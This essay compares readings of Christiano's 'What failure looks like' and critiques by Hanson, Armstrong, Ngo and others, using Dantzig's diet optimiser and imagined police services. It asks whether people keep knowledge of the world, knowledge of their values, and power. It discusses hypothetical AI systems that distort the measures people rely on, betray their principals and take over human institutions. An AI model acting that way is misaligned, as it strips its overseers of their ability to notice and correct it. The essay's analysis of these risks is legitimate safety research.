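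The baffled city avoids this problem because its knowledge comes from a slow, expensive survey that produces one figure a year. If the service changes 1,000 rules in a year, that figure can't show which changes prevented crimes, while reports arrive every day and can be matched to each change. So residents can know the true number of crimes and still have a service that developers trained on reports. The service can also distort the survey, so residents who rely on it can be wrong about the number of crimes. People who simply know the number can't be wrong about it, but no city has that kind of knowledge.

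Some goals would stay hard to measure even if people had all the facts about the present, such as goals whose results lie far in the future. A contract that makes the courts depend on the police service might harm the city in sixty years, but even a complete record of this year's events would not include that harm. Residents would have to predict it, which means understanding why the arrangement should turn out well or badly. So for distant outcomes, knowledge of the world is hard to separate from knowledge of the workings.

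The other difficulty is that a goal can depend on unsettled values. Christiano contrasts reported life satisfaction with a good life. Someone with a full record of a man's life might still be unable to measure how good it was if neither of them had decided what a good life is. Bob's vote involves both difficulties, because he wants to know what electing Alice would lead to in the long run and whether he would want it. Most of the essay's examples about crime and money would no longer be convincing if people knew all the facts, but the example of Bob would be almost as convincing as before.

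### Knowing how a system works and being able to change it

Understanding how a system works helps people repair it only while they have the power to act on what they learn. Suppose the engineers finally explain the police service in the twelfth year, and find that its contracts with the courts took away the council's authority in the tenth. With the same explanation in the eighth year, the council could have refused the contracts, but by the twelfth it can only learn why it no longer has the power to do so.

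In Part II of his essay, Christiano writes that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems depend on the suppressor having an "epistemic advantage", meaning that it knows more or reasons better than the systems it is trying to catch. On this view, control requires knowledge, but he doesn't say that knowledge is enough.

In his post, Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom, and doubted that smarter agents would leave the child worse off. Christiano replied that the child is worse off when the *neighbouring* king gets much smarter advisers. The child then has to defer more and more to their own advisers, because competition between the kingdoms has become too complex for them to understand.

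This reply combines ignorance with rivalry. If the child could follow the advisers' reasoning, it would be easier to choose among them and to restrain the worst. But even a child who understood everything would have to defer or lose the war if the child took a week to reach each decision and the neighbour's advisers took an hour.

Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), answered Hanson with historical cases of agents who betrayed their rulers. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V and deposed him. Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuse by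 powerful AI. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) puts his objection in terms of contracts, since the literature Hanson relies on assumes that somebody can enforce them.

A commenter pointed out that Armstrong had chosen rulers who fell. Testing whether a gap in wisdom makes advisers more dangerous would require comparing how often advisers deposed children and adults. The criticism is fair if the cases are used as evidence about smarter agents, but they still illustrate the difference between knowledge and power, since the Guangxu Emperor presumably knew who was holding him captive.

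### Dantzig's 500 gallons of vinegar

In December 2019, a forum writer called Grue_Slinky argued that people who gain a powerful new method apply it as widely as they can, quickly notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. The example was George Dantzig, who in 1947 developed the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum within fixed limits.

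Dantzig told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990), and Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes much of it. An early test of his method was to find the cheapest adequate diet, using the economist George Stigler's published data on 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 person-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year. Stigler had estimated the cost partly by trial and error and was only 24 cents off.

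In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Let *x_j* be the amount of food *j* he eats, and *c_j* the weight of one unit of it without the water, which is a proxy for how full the food makes a person feel. The program maximised the sum of *c_j* × *x_j* over more than 500 foods, while keeping to the calorie limit and the nutritional requirements.

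The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all of its weight counted towards feeling full. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. After he set a limit of three, the program recommended two pounds of bran a day, which his wife, Anne, thought would put him in hospital. When he limited bran too, the program substituted two pounds of blackstrap molasses.

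Grue_Slinky wrote that Dantzig then went with a common-sense diet. By Dantzig's account, Anne took charge and designed a diet that used some good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds. That ending suits Grue_Slinky's argument rather well, because the Dantzigs dropped the bad solutions and kept what was useful.

They could do so because they had nearly everything that people in the whimper story lose. The menu stated exactly how much vinegar Dantzig was to drink, and he found out what was wrong with the bouillon from one mouthful of broth. They knew they wanted him to lose weight without going hungry or ending up in hospital. They also had power, since Anne cooked the meals and the computer could only print a list. Knowing how the computer produced the menu mattered less. Dantzig needed that knowledge to trace the vinegar to an error in the data, but Anne could laugh at the menu without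 it.

A colleague, Ray Fulkerson, thought Dantzig was crazy to try this, because people in their field normally worked out optimal plans for others to follow. Because Dantzig had to eat the meals himself, he got quick and honest feedback on his mistakes. A police chief doesn't get that kind of feedback about a district when he lives elsewhere and his service discourages reports from it.

Stigler warned that scientists had set nutritional standards "perhaps prematurely" and had probably not yet discovered every essential nutrient. A diet could therefore meet all nine of his requirements, look and taste normal at dinner, and still do damage over twenty years. The switch from bran to molasses is also a problem for Grue_Slinky's argument, because it shows how a new restriction can lead an optimiser to the nearest option that the restriction doesn't rule out.

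Grue_Slinky made the assumption about values openly. Someone in 1950 might have worried that people would forget about love, honour and justice because no algorithm could handle them. Computers spread, and people went on valuing all three. Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence of the whimper story by the end of the 2010s, even though machine learning was already widely used. This second point assumes that the evidence would be visible, which is reasonable for the early part of the story, when people still notice and correct bad proxies, but less so for the end.

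A commenter replied that Dantzig could ignore the program's recommendations, whereas the systems in the whimper story act on their own and make subtler mistakes. People might therefore lose both the chance to notice a bad solution and the power to refuse it.

### Would people stop harmful uses of AI?

Ngo's 2021 critique started from the general expectations that a new technology's benefits usually outweigh its harms and that people will stop any use of it that is bad for humanity. He called the second less reliable, because plenty of apparently harmful uses continue. But a slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, so he expected unprecedented support for preventing it, all else equal.

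But support depends on how much harm people *see*. In the uninformed city, 900 people a year suffer a crime, while residents believe the number is 400 and that things have never been better, so the extra harm produces no extra support. Ngo's expectation therefore assumes that people know about the world, including some idea of what is causing the harm, and that their values are settled enough for them to call the results bad. It doesn't require them to understand the workings, because a government can ban a product without knowing how it operates.

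He gave reasons to expect that the facts would come out. On manipulation, he argued that an AI impersonating a person on video would have to do something unusual to take control of a viewer's mind, and that tools could detect this. He expected people to be sceptical of the danger until they saw convincing demonstrations. He compared addictive AI to heroin, which many people avoid because everyone knows it is addictive. These are arguments that people would keep their knowledge of particular dangers, and they are weaker for harms that build up over decades and have no obvious first victim.

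Ngo also gave reasons to think that people would keep the power to intervene. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks, and once politicians and the public turn against even the largest companies, those companies can do little to resist punitive laws. The biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, so he doubted that competition would force them into catastrophic choices. In this half of his argument, he answers readers who think the story is about influence, and whether he is right here doesn't depend on what people know.

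### Outcry, lawsuits and regulation

A post from February 2024, *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, puts the chance that either part of Christiano's essay leads to an existential catastrophe below 0.1%. It assumes that each AI system is far from being able to take over, runs less than about 1% of the world, and has its own goals. It also assumes that companies and governments deploy the systems years apart, so they can learn from each failure. If an AI-run company used too much oxygen, the writer expects there would be a public outcry, lawsuits, political pressure and plenty of time to regulate.

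The post attributes the oxygen example to Christiano's essay, which doesn't mention oxygen. The example is an unusually easy case. Instruments can measure oxygen, people know they want to breathe, and those harmed can go to courts and legislatures that still work. So the example implicitly gives people knowledge of the world, knowledge of their own values, and power. If the harm were instead a slow fall in victims' willingness to call the police, it would be unclear whether people had either kind of knowledge, and an outcry might be less certain too.

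One commenter took the loss of power to be decisive, replying that the oxygen example applies only very early in the story, before people lose actual control over the media and government. After that, AI systems would settle the matter by negotiating with one another, and human complaints would count only if some of the systems cared about them. Another commenter focused on the loss of knowledge. They thought at least some of the AI systems would understand what was going on, so people could probably avoid the problems if they knew what those systems knew.

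The writer tied the outcome to when people realise that an AI-led team is close to being able to take over. If they realise early, they ban that use of AI. If they realise just in time, they fight and win, and if slightly too late, they fight and lose. If they realise much too late, there may be no fight at all, which the writer suggested might be the whimper story. On this account, people who find out soon enough can always act.

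The writer made the same assumption about social media. When a commenter said that society was reacting to its harms without much effect, the writer answered that people haven't banned it, so they must think it does more good than harm overall. The writer cited Dutch secondary schools, which had stopped pupils from using smartphones during lessons, as evidence that bans are possible. But people might also fail to ban something because they don't know what it does, can't agree, or lack the power. The same reasoning would lead an observer to conclude that the residents of the powerless city were happy with their police.

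After reading the comments, the writer accepted that Christiano's systems might be more powerful than the post had assumed, and became less confident of the 0.1% limit. The writer still thought extinction unlikely, because AI systems in different jobs would check one another. If an AI chief executive let a factory use too much oxygen, an AI journalist would report it and an AI policymaker would write a rule. The journalist's reports would help a great deal if it were trying to inform its readers. But if the newspaper had chosen it because it sold many subscriptions, this check would work only if readers could tell whether its stories were true.

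The post also expects plenty of warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Christiano was less sure, and wrote in Part II of his essay that people who are good at catching small failures early may never experience a medium-sized one.

### What it takes to notice decline

The claim that people would notice if society were getting worse assumes that they have evidence about their situation that the systems responsible for it don't control, a record or memory of how things used to be, and values that have stayed steady enough for them to see the change as a loss. If "people" means the public and not a few individuals, those who notice must also be able to find one another and learn that they agree. If the decline lies mostly in the future, people must be able to tell where present arrangements are leading. The claim doesn't assume that they understand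 how any AI system works, and it leaves open whether they could do anything once they had noticed.

On some readings, the story doesn't depend on noticing. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, for example, treats the work of Kulveit and colleagues as further support for the whimper story and describes the danger as an erosion of human influence. The table lists this reading alongside those of others who have defended or criticised the story.

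| Reader or critic | Loss they take the story to turn on | What they assume people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Knowledge of the world | Clear standards for a good life |
| Dai, on values | Knowledge of one's values, or good conditions for working them out | In some cases, AI systems that try to help |
| Shah | Influence | Good lives |
| *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* | Influence | Not specified |
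| Hanson on Overcoming Bias | Knowledge of what agents know and do | Institutions that limit abuse |
| Grue_Slinky | Knowledge of bad results and of one's values | Both, and the power to drop bad solutions |
| Ngo, in his 2021 critique | Knowledge that a disaster is happening | That knowledge, and the power to regulate |
| *What failure looks like is not an existential risk* | Knowledge of the danger in time to act | Visible harms, shared values and working institutions |
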